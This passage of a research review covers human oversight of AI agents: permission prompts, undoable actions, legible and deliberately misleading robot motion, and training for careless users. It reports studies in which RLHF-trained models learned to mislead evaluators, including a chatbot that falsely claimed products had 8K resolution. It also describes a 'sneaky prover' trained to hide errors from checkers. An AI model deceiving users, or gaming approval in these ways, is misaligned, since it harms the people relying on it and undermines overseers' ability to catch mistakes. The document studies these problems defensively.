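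Fatigue is a poor explanation for this, since the third group saw fewer requests than the first and approved a larger share of them. Selection explains part of the difference in approval rates, because people who had chosen "never" didn't get a request to approve. But it can't explain why the third group blocked fewer actions overall, since that total includes everything their "never" rules blocked. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already made the important decision, but Yan's study can't show whether this is right.

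The results also don't measure harm, because no real money or data was at stake and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. The categories were broad, so a rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. But that breadth doesn't explain the choices about private information, where "never" would have blocked only excessive actions and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask".

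Yan suggests that a system could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions. After the user approves several messages to one person, it might offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. But repeated approval may reflect haste or fatigue rather than a real preference, as Salerno and colleagues point out. A system that turned such approvals into permanent permissions by itself would turn a bad habit into a rule, so the user should at least have to confirm each new rule.

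### Requests that state the consequences

Clearer approval requests might help people who do read them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had said that an auditor should receive only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices several steps earlier. The recipient was correct and the file's name looked ordinary, so the request alone gave no reason to refuse.

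Each volunteer saw one of four designs. The fourth design added a sentence describing what the action would do given the earlier steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. The volunteer still had to judge whether this was allowed.

| Request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
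| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the final step, from the log to the stated consequence, is less certain. The adjusted difference favoured the consequence statement by 7.9 percentage points, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

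The better requests also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 100 requests a day, the extra 17 seconds each add up to nearly half an hour, and users who resent that may turn the requests off. The improvement may also be smaller in everyday use. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Someone who meets one unsafe request in 1,000 may stop reading the requests, however well the designer has worded them. The better requests make most sense for the few actions that could do serious damage.

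The summary of consequences also has to be true. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitoring software that works out those consequences, and it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. A user who had learned to rely on the summary might well approve the violations that the software missed.

### Actions that users can undo

If an action is easy to undo, the user doesn't have to judge it beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent sees a summary of what each command did to the files and can go back to an earlier state. The user reviews the remaining changes together at the end. The system interrupts the user earlier only for sensitive access, such as reading a file outside the project.

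They tested the system with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documents. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it considered the changes normal, but they were still pending the user's decision, so none of the 11 commands had yet done lasting harm. On 112 routine tasks, the system interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and success rates were similar (99 and 98 per cent).

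This is the only one of the four remedies that reduced both interruptions and damage in its tests, but no people took part in those tests. A program answered the permission requests, and Zhong and colleagues counted the three remaining cases as ones that a user *could* correct. A user who accepted the final list without reading it would still lose the files. The final review may be easier than dozens of separate requests, because it comes once and shows what has changed, but a user who gets a long list at the end of a working day might also approve it too quickly.

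Some actions can't wait in this way. Once an agent has read a password or sent an email, no file system can undo it, so the user still has to decide beforehand. Salerno and colleagues recommend that every request show whether the action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when it can't. A user could then reasonably approve a recoverable deletion at a glance and spend more time on an email. Training agents to prefer recoverable actions could further reduce how many of these decisions users face.

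## Making behaviour legible, including to distracted people

A robot doesn't ask a pedestrian for approval before turning into their path, so the pedestrian has to judge from its movements what it will do next. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that can help. Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and correctly, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

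Suppose a robot hand reaches for the right-hand one of two cups that are close together. A straight line is predictable, because people who know the goal expect the hand to take the shortest path. But the line leads towards both cups for much of the way, so it isn't very legible. If the hand swings out to the right first, an observer can soon tell that it is reaching for the right-hand cup. This curve is more legible but less predictable, since someone who knew the goal wouldn't have expected a detour.

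Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference between legible and predictable motion to handwriting. People write carefully when someone else has to read the text, and in their usual scrawl when they keep a diary. Which kind of motion is more useful depends on what the observer already knows. A colleague who has just asked the robot for the right-hand cup gains nothing from a curved path that shows the robot's target early, but someone about to reach for one of the cups needs that information to avoid reaching for the same one.

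### A model of the observer

To plan a legible movement, a robot needs an observer model, which is a formal description of what a person will infer from its behaviour. The usual model assumes that people expect robots to be efficient, so a goal seems unlikely if the path so far would be a costly way to reach it. In the version used by Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, the observer gives each goal *g* the probability

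P(*g* | path) = exp(−C(path, *g*) / λ) / Σ exp(−C(path, *g′*) / λ)

C(path, *g*) is the cost, such as distance, of reaching *g* by way of the path so far. The sum covers all possible goals, so the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter λ stands for inattention. The higher it is, the less a difference in cost affects the observer's belief.

Take two goals whose costs differ by 2. The probability of the cheaper goal is

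- 1 / (1 + exp(−2/1)) = 88% at inattention 1
- 1 / (1 + exp(−2/4)) = 62% at inattention 4

A movement by the robot that nearly convinces an attentive observer of its goal leaves an inattentive one close to guessing. To make the inattentive observer 88 per cent sure, the robot would need a path on which the costs differ by 8. An extremely inattentive observer would think all goals equally likely whatever the robot did.

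This formula assumes that the observer considered every goal equally likely beforehand. Someone with a strong expectation, such as a pedestrian who assumes that self-driving cars yield as often as human drivers, starts from different odds. If the observer initially thought the costlier goal nine times as likely as the cheaper one, the movement in the example would leave them only 45 per cent sure of the cheaper one, even at inattention 1.

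The parameter describes a person who watches the whole movement but draws only vague conclusions from it. Someone reading a phone is more likely to miss the start of the movement, then look up and see the rest clearly. A bigger swing might help the first person, but the phone user needs a signal that is still visible when they look up.

### Scoring a path

Dragan and her colleagues score the legibility of a whole path as follows:

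legibility = ∫ P(*G\** | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

*G\** is the robot's true goal, and P(*G\** | path up to *t*) is the probability the observer assigns to that goal after watching up to time *t*. The weight *f*(*t*) makes early moments count more. A common choice is *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the movement. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

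To illustrate the score, suppose the two cups stand 10 cm apart, one on each side of a point 50 cm in front of the hand. Cost is distance in centimetres, and inattention is 1. Halfway along the straight line to the right-hand cup, the hand is 25.1 cm from that cup and 26.1 cm from the left-hand one, so the observer is 73 per cent sure that the hand is reaching for the right-hand cup. Halfway along a curve that swings 10 cm to the right, the hand is 25.5 cm from the right-hand cup and 29.2 cm from the left-hand one, and the observer is 97 per cent sure.

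| Distance covered towards the cups | Weight | Probability of the right-hand cup, straight line | Probability of the right-hand cup, curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter | 3 | 58% | 86% |
| Half | 2 | 73% | 97% |
| Three quarters | 1 | 94% | over 99% |
| **Legibility score** | | **0.61** | **0.75** |

The straight line's score is (4 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.58 + 2 × 0.73 + 1 × 0.94) / 10 = 0.61. The curve scores 0.75 and is only about 5 per cent longer.

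A robot can find such a curve by starting with the straight line and repeatedly making small changes that raise the score. Its designers don't need to tell it to exaggerate. The curve depends on where the other cups are, and it has to swing wider when the cups are closer together. With three cups in a row, the straight line is already the most legible path to the middle one, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the others.

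The emphasis on early moments suits someone who watches from the start, but not the phone user who looks up late. Dragan and Srinivasa show that changing the weights moves the exaggeration earlier or later in the path, so a designer could place it where the phone user would still see it.

### Testing the idea on observers

The original experiment used videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm, each moving towards one of two neighbouring objects. The researchers recruited 432 people online. Some drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the movement matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which object was the goal.

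People recognised the goal sooner and more reliably from the legible paths. On a score that rewarded early correct answers and gave nothing for wrong ones, they averaged 6.75 with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones. Guessing at a random moment would have earned 2.5. The predictable paths matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on average, but only for the dot and the human arm.

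With HERB, the curve matched people's expectations at least as well as the straight line. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big the robot would have to reach round the other object. Another thought it would move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The observer model was based on the assumption that everybody expects the shortest path, which was wrong for this robot. A designer therefore has to find out what people expect from a particular machine before calculating which movement will be clear to them.

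The experiment also provides little evidence about distracted observers, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed a simple attention check, such as naming the colour of the dot.

More exaggeration doesn't always make a movement clearer. In the two-cup case, each further swing to the right raises the calculated score a little, so the formula sets no limit. But Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggeration helped people recognise the goal only up to a point, after which it confused them and made them less confident. They may then decide that the robot is broken or is doing something the formula doesn't count among the possible goals. The researchers therefore limited how inefficient the path could be. They suggest setting this limit by testing when further exaggeration makes people worse at guessing.

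Legible motion also seems to help when people work alongside a robot instead of watching a video. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that legible and predictable movements improved performance on a shared physical task and increased people's trust and comfort.

### Meeting a robot in a corridor

A pedestrian who meets a robot has to walk past it while working out what it will do. Goyal and colleagues studied this in a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. In their first study, 45 people recruited at a university walked back and forth, putting coloured stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot drove in the opposite direction. Each person did five rounds of six crossings, and the robot behaved differently in each round:

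- **Destination:** It moved so as to make clear which end of the corridor it was heading for.
- **Fixed side:** It signalled early whether it would pass on the left or the right, with the side chosen at random beforehand.
- **Adaptive side:** It predicted which side the pedestrian would take and signalled that it would use the other.
- **Social Momentum:** This existing method strengthens whichever passing side is already emerging from the movements of both.
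- **No signal:** It avoided collisions and made progress, but did nothing to show its intentions.

The researchers tracked how people walked and asked them to rate the robot after each round. The table also shows how long before their closest approach the person and the robot were already on course to pass with at least 0.8 metres between their centres.

| Robot's behaviour | Competence rating (1–9) | Discomfort rating (1–9) | Safe gap settled before passing | Robot's share of the avoidance |
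|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People walked more smoothly, with lower average acceleration, when the robot signalled a passing side in any of the three ways than when it signalled its destination or nothing. But they rated only the two adaptive versions more favourably. They considered the fixed-side robot no more competent than the one without signals, and one person complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

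The destination signal had little chance of doing well here, because pedestrians already knew that a robot driving along a corridor was heading for the end in front of it. In a corridor, the legible path and the predictable path are the same. A destination signal could be much more useful in a restaurant, where a robot carrying a tray might stop at any of twenty tables.

The study found no significant differences between the five robots in how much people's paths wandered, how much effort and time pressure people felt, or how well they thought they had performed. It also found none in how strongly people agreed that they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot wanted to go, which was its most direct question about legibility. But people may have taken "where" to mean the end of the corridor, which was obvious every time.

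Because of that null result, Goyal and colleagues added the comparison of safe gaps after the main analysis. They interpret a longer time as a sign that the pedestrian understood the robot's intention earlier. But a robot that swerves early creates a safe gap even if the pedestrian isn't looking. The robots with the longest times also did the most to avoid a collision, so part of their advantage may come from getting out of the way rather than from being legible.

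The fixed-side robot is the best evidence that the signal itself helps. It didn't choose its side to suit the pedestrian, yet people walked more smoothly beside it than beside the robot without signals. Local custom doesn't explain this either. In 69 per cent of all encounters, people and robots passed on one side, apparently the customary one, but with the fixed-side robot only 51 per cent did. However, the study didn't include a robot that always kept to the customary side, which would be the simplest alternative and need no observer model.

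The corridor results suggest that designers should first ask what the person nearby needs to know. In Macau, the woman needed to know whether the robot was following her. A robot waiting for her to move would stand still behind her, but so might one that was following her when she stopped. Backing away by two metres should have been much easier to interpret, because it would have sensibly made room for her and a robot trying to follow her would have had little reason to do it.

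### When the pedestrian is distracted

In the second study, 45 other people did the sticker task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They met the adaptive-side robot, Social Momentum and the robot without signals. Compared with the undistracted group, they walked more slowly (0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11) and rated the mental demand about twice as high.

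Legible motion still helped them walk more smoothly. Their average acceleration was significantly lower with Social Momentum than with no signal. It was also lower with the adaptive-side robot, but that difference could be due to chance. A safe gap was established 2.35 seconds before passing with Social Momentum, compared with 1.78 with the adaptive-side robot and 0.81 with no signal.

Distracted people gave all three robots similar ratings, even though the robots affected how people walked. Their ratings of competence and discomfort varied less than those of the undistracted group. A company that relied on a questionnaire to choose between these robots would have found no reason to prefer any of them.

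Goyal and colleagues predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no evidence of this. They took their undistracted data from the first study, so they were comparing two separate groups that hadn't been randomly assigned. In a further analysis, the advantage of Social Momentum over no signal seemed to grow with walking speed, but the overall test for this pattern wasn't significant.

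The figures also give more reason to doubt that the safe gap measures understanding. With the robot that gave no signal, the gap was settled 0.28 seconds before passing for attentive people and 0.81 seconds before for distracted ones, yet distracted people are unlikely to have understood the robot sooner. The robot did 14 per cent of the avoiding with attentive people and 20 per cent with distracted ones, which may explain part of the difference.

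The distraction was mild compared with that in a busy street. Ninety-one per cent of participants answered all the questions about the passage correctly, so they had some attention to spare. The robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, and a gong signalled when to set off, so participants knew a robot would be coming towards them. Someone who walks out of a lift while typing a message has no such warning. The study also didn't test the inattention parameter, because the robots weren't adjusted for distracted people. It is therefore still unclear whether a robot should exaggerate more when it sees somebody looking at a phone.

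### What legible motion costs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, measured how much time a legible detour adds, using a robot arm designed to help people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps move the arm towards it. When 15 people used the arm to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart, legible assistance took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, or 12 per cent longer, but the users' joystick input fell by 27 per cent.

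A simulation with 20 people suggests why users did less. The program paused halfway, and participants had to say which object it was helping them reach. With ordinary assistance they answered correctly in 54 per cent of trials, hardly better than a coin toss, so they had good reason to keep steering. With moderately legible assistance they were right in 96 per cent. A stronger setting raised this to 99 per cent, but some people found it too assertive, and average ratings of the collaboration didn't improve further.

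A legible movement can also show the user that the robot has guessed wrong, in time to correct it. But Liu and colleagues warn that a confident wrong guess might be harder to ignore when the robot expresses it clearly, though they didn't test such cases. A user who isn't sure which of two medicine bottles is right might take the robot's decisive movement towards one as a sign that it's the correct bottle.

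Even people who can tell what a robot is aiming for may not respond correctly. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole if it was about to make a mistake. Legible motion didn't significantly change how often people missed a mistake or intervened unnecessarily, and it didn't lead them to intervene earlier.

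The robot's competence made more difference. When it was heading for failure in 75 per cent of trials, people let 11.3 per cent of those failures happen, compared with 2.8 per cent when it was heading for failure in 25 per cent. Wang and colleagues had expected people to let more of the better robot's failures happen, because they would trust it more and watch it less. They suggest that people expected more from the better robot and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt.

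The study had only ten people for each combination of competence and movement, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of legibility. Legible motion could also do little to reveal half of the failures, because in those the robot was going to put the shape down near the correct hole but not in it. A clear movement towards the right area might even have reassured people.

### Several observers, and hiding from some of them

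A movement that is clear to one person can bother another. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the most legible path passes closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because that shows which of two goals the robot is heading for. If the obstacle is a bystander, the same path might startle them. A minimum distance from people would prevent this, but might also rule out the most legible path.

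Observers also see different parts of a movement. A curve near the start doesn't help somebody who first sees the robot when it comes round a corner. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate a separate legibility score for each observer, based only on the part of the path that observer can see. They then multiply each score by a number for how much the robot should help that observer, and look for the path with the highest total.

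That number can be negative. For an observer who *shouldn't* know the goal, the planner uses 1 minus the legibility score, so it rewards paths that leave the person unsure or mistaken about where the robot is going. The robot might head towards a decoy first, or stay out of that observer's sight. Yammanuru and colleagues have military operations and games in mind, but it could also make sense for a courier robot to hide its destination from thieves.

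Hiding a goal takes nearly the same technique as revealing it. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a single setting from −1 to 1 changes a robot arm's movements from as ambiguous as possible to as legible as possible. They tested it only in simulation. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on AI systems that plan with people's beliefs in mind, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) also point out that the same models of those beliefs can be used to deceive people.

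The possibility that a robot will deliberately mislead some observers is a serious objection to legibility as a safety measure. Passers-by can't see whether the robot's owner has set it to inform them. The more experience they have with robots whose movements reliably show where they are going, the more a misleading curve in a robot's path will convince them. This risk is a reason for rules on whom a robot in a public place may mislead. It isn't a reason to give up legible motion, because a robot that moves without taking observers into account can also mislead them.

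### Legible policies and plans

A destination is a simple kind of goal, and many agents don't have one. A cleaning robot or a trading program follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) extends legibility to policies. Its agent assumes the observer has a model of it with the same structure as its own, and favours actions that show which of several policies it is following.

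They apply this to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Such a program can give each action *a* in situation *s* a value *Q*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The legible version adjusts this value:

*Q*ₗₑ₉(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α log P(policy | *s*, *a*)

P(policy | *s*, *a*) is the probability the observer assigns to the agent's true policy after seeing the action. Its logarithm is zero when the observer is certain of that policy and falls as they become less sure, so ambiguous actions lose value in proportion to α.

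Persiani and Hellström tested the method with simulated agents that walked through tunnels with coloured areas and obstacles. They trained a separate policy for each colour by rewarding the agent for walking on that colour. The legible agents also kept off the other colours, even though walking on them did no harm, because this made it clearer which colour they preferred.

| Weight on legibility (α) | Legibility | Tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle |
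|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 87% |

Most of the gain in legibility came at low weights. Raising α from 1 to 5 added only 0.03 to the legibility score but reduced the success rate by eight percentage points. If the obstacles were people, the most legible agent could do far more harm by hitting them than its legibility prevented. The legibility scores come from the calculated observer, so they don't measure how well people would recognise the policies.

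Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, apply the idea to plans, which are sequences of steps such as fetching and pouring. Their observer judges how well the steps seen so far fit each goal by calculating

*R* = cost of the cheapest plan / cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed steps

*R* is 1 if the observed steps are part of an efficient plan for that goal, and lower if they would waste effort. The probability of a goal is proportional to exp(*R*/τ), where τ has much the same role as inattention.

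For example, a kitchen robot might make either tea or coffee in four steps: boil water, fetch a cup, fetch the tea bag or the coffee, and pour. If it boils the water first, *R* is 1 for both drinks and the observer learns nothing. If it fetches the tea bag first, *R* stays at 1 for tea, but making coffee would now take five steps in total, so *R* for coffee falls to 4/5. With τ at 0.1, the observer is 88 per cent sure that the robot is making tea.

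Making the tea takes four steps in either order, so legibility adds no steps in this example. In Persiani and Hellström's tests on standard planning problems, legibility usually reduced efficiency, and some kinds of task left less room for improvement than others.

A robot can make its plan legible only if it knows what the observer believes about the task. If it fetches the tea tin first to show that it is making tea, an observer who thinks the tin contains coffee will be misled sooner. Persiani and Hellström have the robot evaluate its plan using an estimate of the observer's model of the task instead of its own model. That estimate can also be wrong, in which case the robot may need to explain itself.

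Software agents also work in steps, so they could use the same approach. An agent asked to clean up a desktop could start by creating a folder called "Archive", which would suggest that it intends to sort files rather than delete them. But users rarely watch every step, so the agent may have to announce its plan. In a user study from Persiani and Hellström's work on policies, people guessed a robot's goal much sooner when it announced the most informative steps first than when it listed them in order or in reverse. The most informative steps were usually those that directly achieved the goal. The desktop agent should therefore announce "delete 400 files" before "open the folder", even though it would open the folder first. An agent built on a language model can write such an announcement itself if it has been trained to be clear and truthful about what it is going to do.

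## Training agents for careless and mistaken users

An agent can clearly announce that it will delete 400 files and still destroy a family's photographs if the user clicks "OK" without reading. Clear behaviour mainly helps people who pay attention. To protect the others, developers would have to train agents on what happens after people respond, including when the response is careless or mistaken.

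### Which user to train for

Let *s* be a situation, *a* the action that the agent's policy chooses in it, and *r* the person's response. *U*(*s*, *a*, *r*) is the value of the outcome, counting harm to other people as well as to the user. Writing E for the average over situations, a developer could look for the policy that maximises one of these:

- **Ideal user:** E[*U*(*s*, *a*, *r\**)], where *r\** is the response of an informed and attentive person
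- **Worst user:** E[minᵣ *U*(*s*, *a*, *r*)], where the person always responds in the most harmful way
- **Realistic users:** E[Σᵣ *H*(*r* | *s*, *a*) *U*(*s*, *a*, *r*)], where *H* is the probability that a real person responds with *r*

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. An agent tidies desktops, and in 5 per cent of jobs it marks for removal a file that the user needs. Losing that file costs $1,000. The agent could ask before deleting anything, which takes $2 worth of the user's time, and a user who reads the request catches every mistake. Or it could move the files to a recovery folder without asking. Users then recover 95 per cent of the wrongly removed files and lose the rest for good.

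| Average cost per job | Ask before deleting | Move to a recoverable folder |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads the request | $2 | 5% × 5% × $1,000 = $2.50 |
| 30% approve unread | $2 + 30% × 5% × $1,000 = $17 | $2.50 |
| Worst user: approves unread, never looks in the folder | $2 + 5% × $1,000 = $52 | 5% × $1,000 = $50 |

A developer who assumes ideal users would train the agent to ask. Asking is the right choice only if fewer than one user in a hundred approves without reading, since 2 + 50*u* = 2.50 gives *u* = 1 per cent. The 30 per cent figure is invented but not far-fetched, because about a fifth of the software practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they approved by default.

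A developer who guards against the worst user gets a different agent again. If a tidy desktop is worth $20, both methods cost more than that, so the best policy is to leave the desktop alone. Such caution would be sensible for a machine that could kill somebody after a single bad response, but for most software it would mean giving up nearly everything useful.

The folder is the better choice under the realistic aim here, but this result depends on the details of *H*. People who approve without reading may also be slow to notice a missing file. If that 30 per cent of users recovered only half of their wrongly removed files, the folder would cost 70% × $2.50 + 30% × $25 = $9.25. This is still well below $17, but no longer close to the cost for an attentive user.

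*H* also depends on the action, since the same person may study a single request but approve the fiftieth with little scrutiny. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) discusses models in which people decide whether to rely on a system by weighing how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. An agent's wording can change all three, so a developer can't measure people's responses once and then treat them as fixed.

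### Why approval is a poor substitute

Developers rarely get to see *U*. The usual substitute is people's approval, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People rate or compare a model's answers.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements.
3. Developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

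People normally give these judgements before they know the outcome. The user of the tidying agent is pleased to see a clean desktop, then discovers months later that the photographs are gone.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators approve 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60 per cent. Training could raise this to 70 per cent by making the model right three-quarters of the time, or by leaving its accuracy unchanged and making its wrong answers convincing enough that evaluators approve 60 per cent of them. Both changes earn the same reward, and the second may be easier. Careless evaluators make this worse because they reward whatever looks right at a glance.

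In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program. After training, the models' work was barely more correct, but people approved more of it and missed more of the mistakes.

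| Task | Change in approval (points) | Change in share of wrong answers approved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | +23.5 |
| Stories, reward model made for the task | +6.0 | +24.1 |
| Programs | +14.3 | +18.3 |

After training, the story model backed up wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to try.

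For a while, researchers cited this as a natural example of ordinary training gone wrong. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code. The training software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500, which left too little to answer the question in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. The trained model could hardly learn to answer correctly under these conditions.

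Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model and gave both models the full story, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the old model seems to have been part of the problem. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming task, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in that task.

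*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team defending the design. The team says that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. That is a fair description of hurried users, but a model that normally has the document it is asked about could earn approval more easily by answering correctly.

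The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. It is better evidence of what happens when a model can't learn the truth but can still earn approval, because the evaluators who believed its arguments had the story. The critics don't dispute the underlying incentive, and they say that training on feedback from users, rather than paid evaluators, has already misled people in real products.

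### Asking for feedback after the consequences

One remedy is to collect the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise customers. In the main task, a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, chooses from three products. Only the chatbot can see each product's features. Waiting for real customers to be disappointed by their purchases would be slow and unkind, so the researchers used a language model to simulate the customer, the purchase and what the customer found out afterwards. They trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the simulated outcome.

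As a chatbot was trained on customers' immediate ratings, their satisfaction rose but the value of their decisions fell. In one example, this chatbot falsely said that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while a chatbot trained on later ratings said that none did.

The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 real people. A decision was worth −1 if the person bought a product that failed the requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought the cheapest product that met it.

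| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In this simple experiment, participants chose from a few fixed questions, read answers prepared in advance, and shopped for products that met requirements the researchers had given them.

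Simulating the outcome can help even when the simulation is inaccurate, mainly because the chatbot's words can't change the result. Persuading a customer to expect 8K resolution doesn't give the simulated television that resolution, so the chatbot no longer gains by exaggerating. But inaccurate simulations can still reinforce the wrong behaviour, especially when the consequences take years to appear.

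Delayed feedback also misses harm that nobody notices. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing got no further information, so their later ratings couldn't reflect whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good product. The problem is worse for the tidying agent. If its training counted a loss only when a user complained, the agent would score as well for deleting rarely opened files, or for leaving a missing file out of the report, as for deleting nothing. Developers would need to compare the files before and after each job, regardless of what the user says.

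### Rewarding what readers come to believe

A chatbot that is often unsure could reduce harm by making its uncertainty clear. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to do this by rewarding it for the accuracy of its readers. The model writes a paragraph on a subject. A reader then uses the paragraph to answer a related question, giving a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is

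reward = log(probability the reader gave to the correct answer)

Suppose the model knows of two possible answers and its favourite is right 80 per cent of the time. If the text leads readers to put 80 per cent on the favourite, the average reward is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. The other options score lower:

| What the text leads readers to believe | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The favourite is 80% likely | −0.50 |
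| The favourite is 99% likely | −0.93 |
| Nothing, so they guess 50:50 | −0.69 |

This reward is highest when readers end up exactly as sure as they should be. Overstating a claim results in a lower reward than leaving it out.

The researchers first had the model answer each question many times and taught it to express how often each claim came up. They then applied the reward, using a program in place of the reader. Real people read the model's text only in the tests. Their forecasts were much better calibrated than those of people who read text from a model trained only to be factual, and their accuracy was similar or better.

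The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, which makes them a good model of somebody who depends entirely on the chatbot, but not of somebody who skims. If a reader skips "I estimate an 80 per cent chance" and remembers only the claim, the reward for that reader drops from −0.50 to −0.93. On these numbers, including the claim is better than omitting it as long as fewer than 45 per cent of readers skip the percentage. A developer could include such readers in training, and the model might then learn to leave out doubtful claims that many people would take as fact, though careful readers would lose some information.

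### Text in which mistakes are easy to spot

The way an answer is written can make it easier or harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school maths problems made its written solutions harder to follow. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds to judge each one had become slower and less accurate.

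Their remedy is a contest in several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earns them for *incorrect* solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again, with the new sneaky solutions added to its examples.

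As the verifier gets harder to fool, the helpful prover has to write solutions that a weak checker can confirm are correct. The verifier in the main experiment had a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and a far smaller one made the training unstable.

The researchers then had people judge the solutions, again with 45 seconds for each. Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, even though the checker used in training was only a small program. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The same training therefore also produces a model that is good at hiding errors from hurried readers, and whoever runs the training has to keep that model away from such readers.

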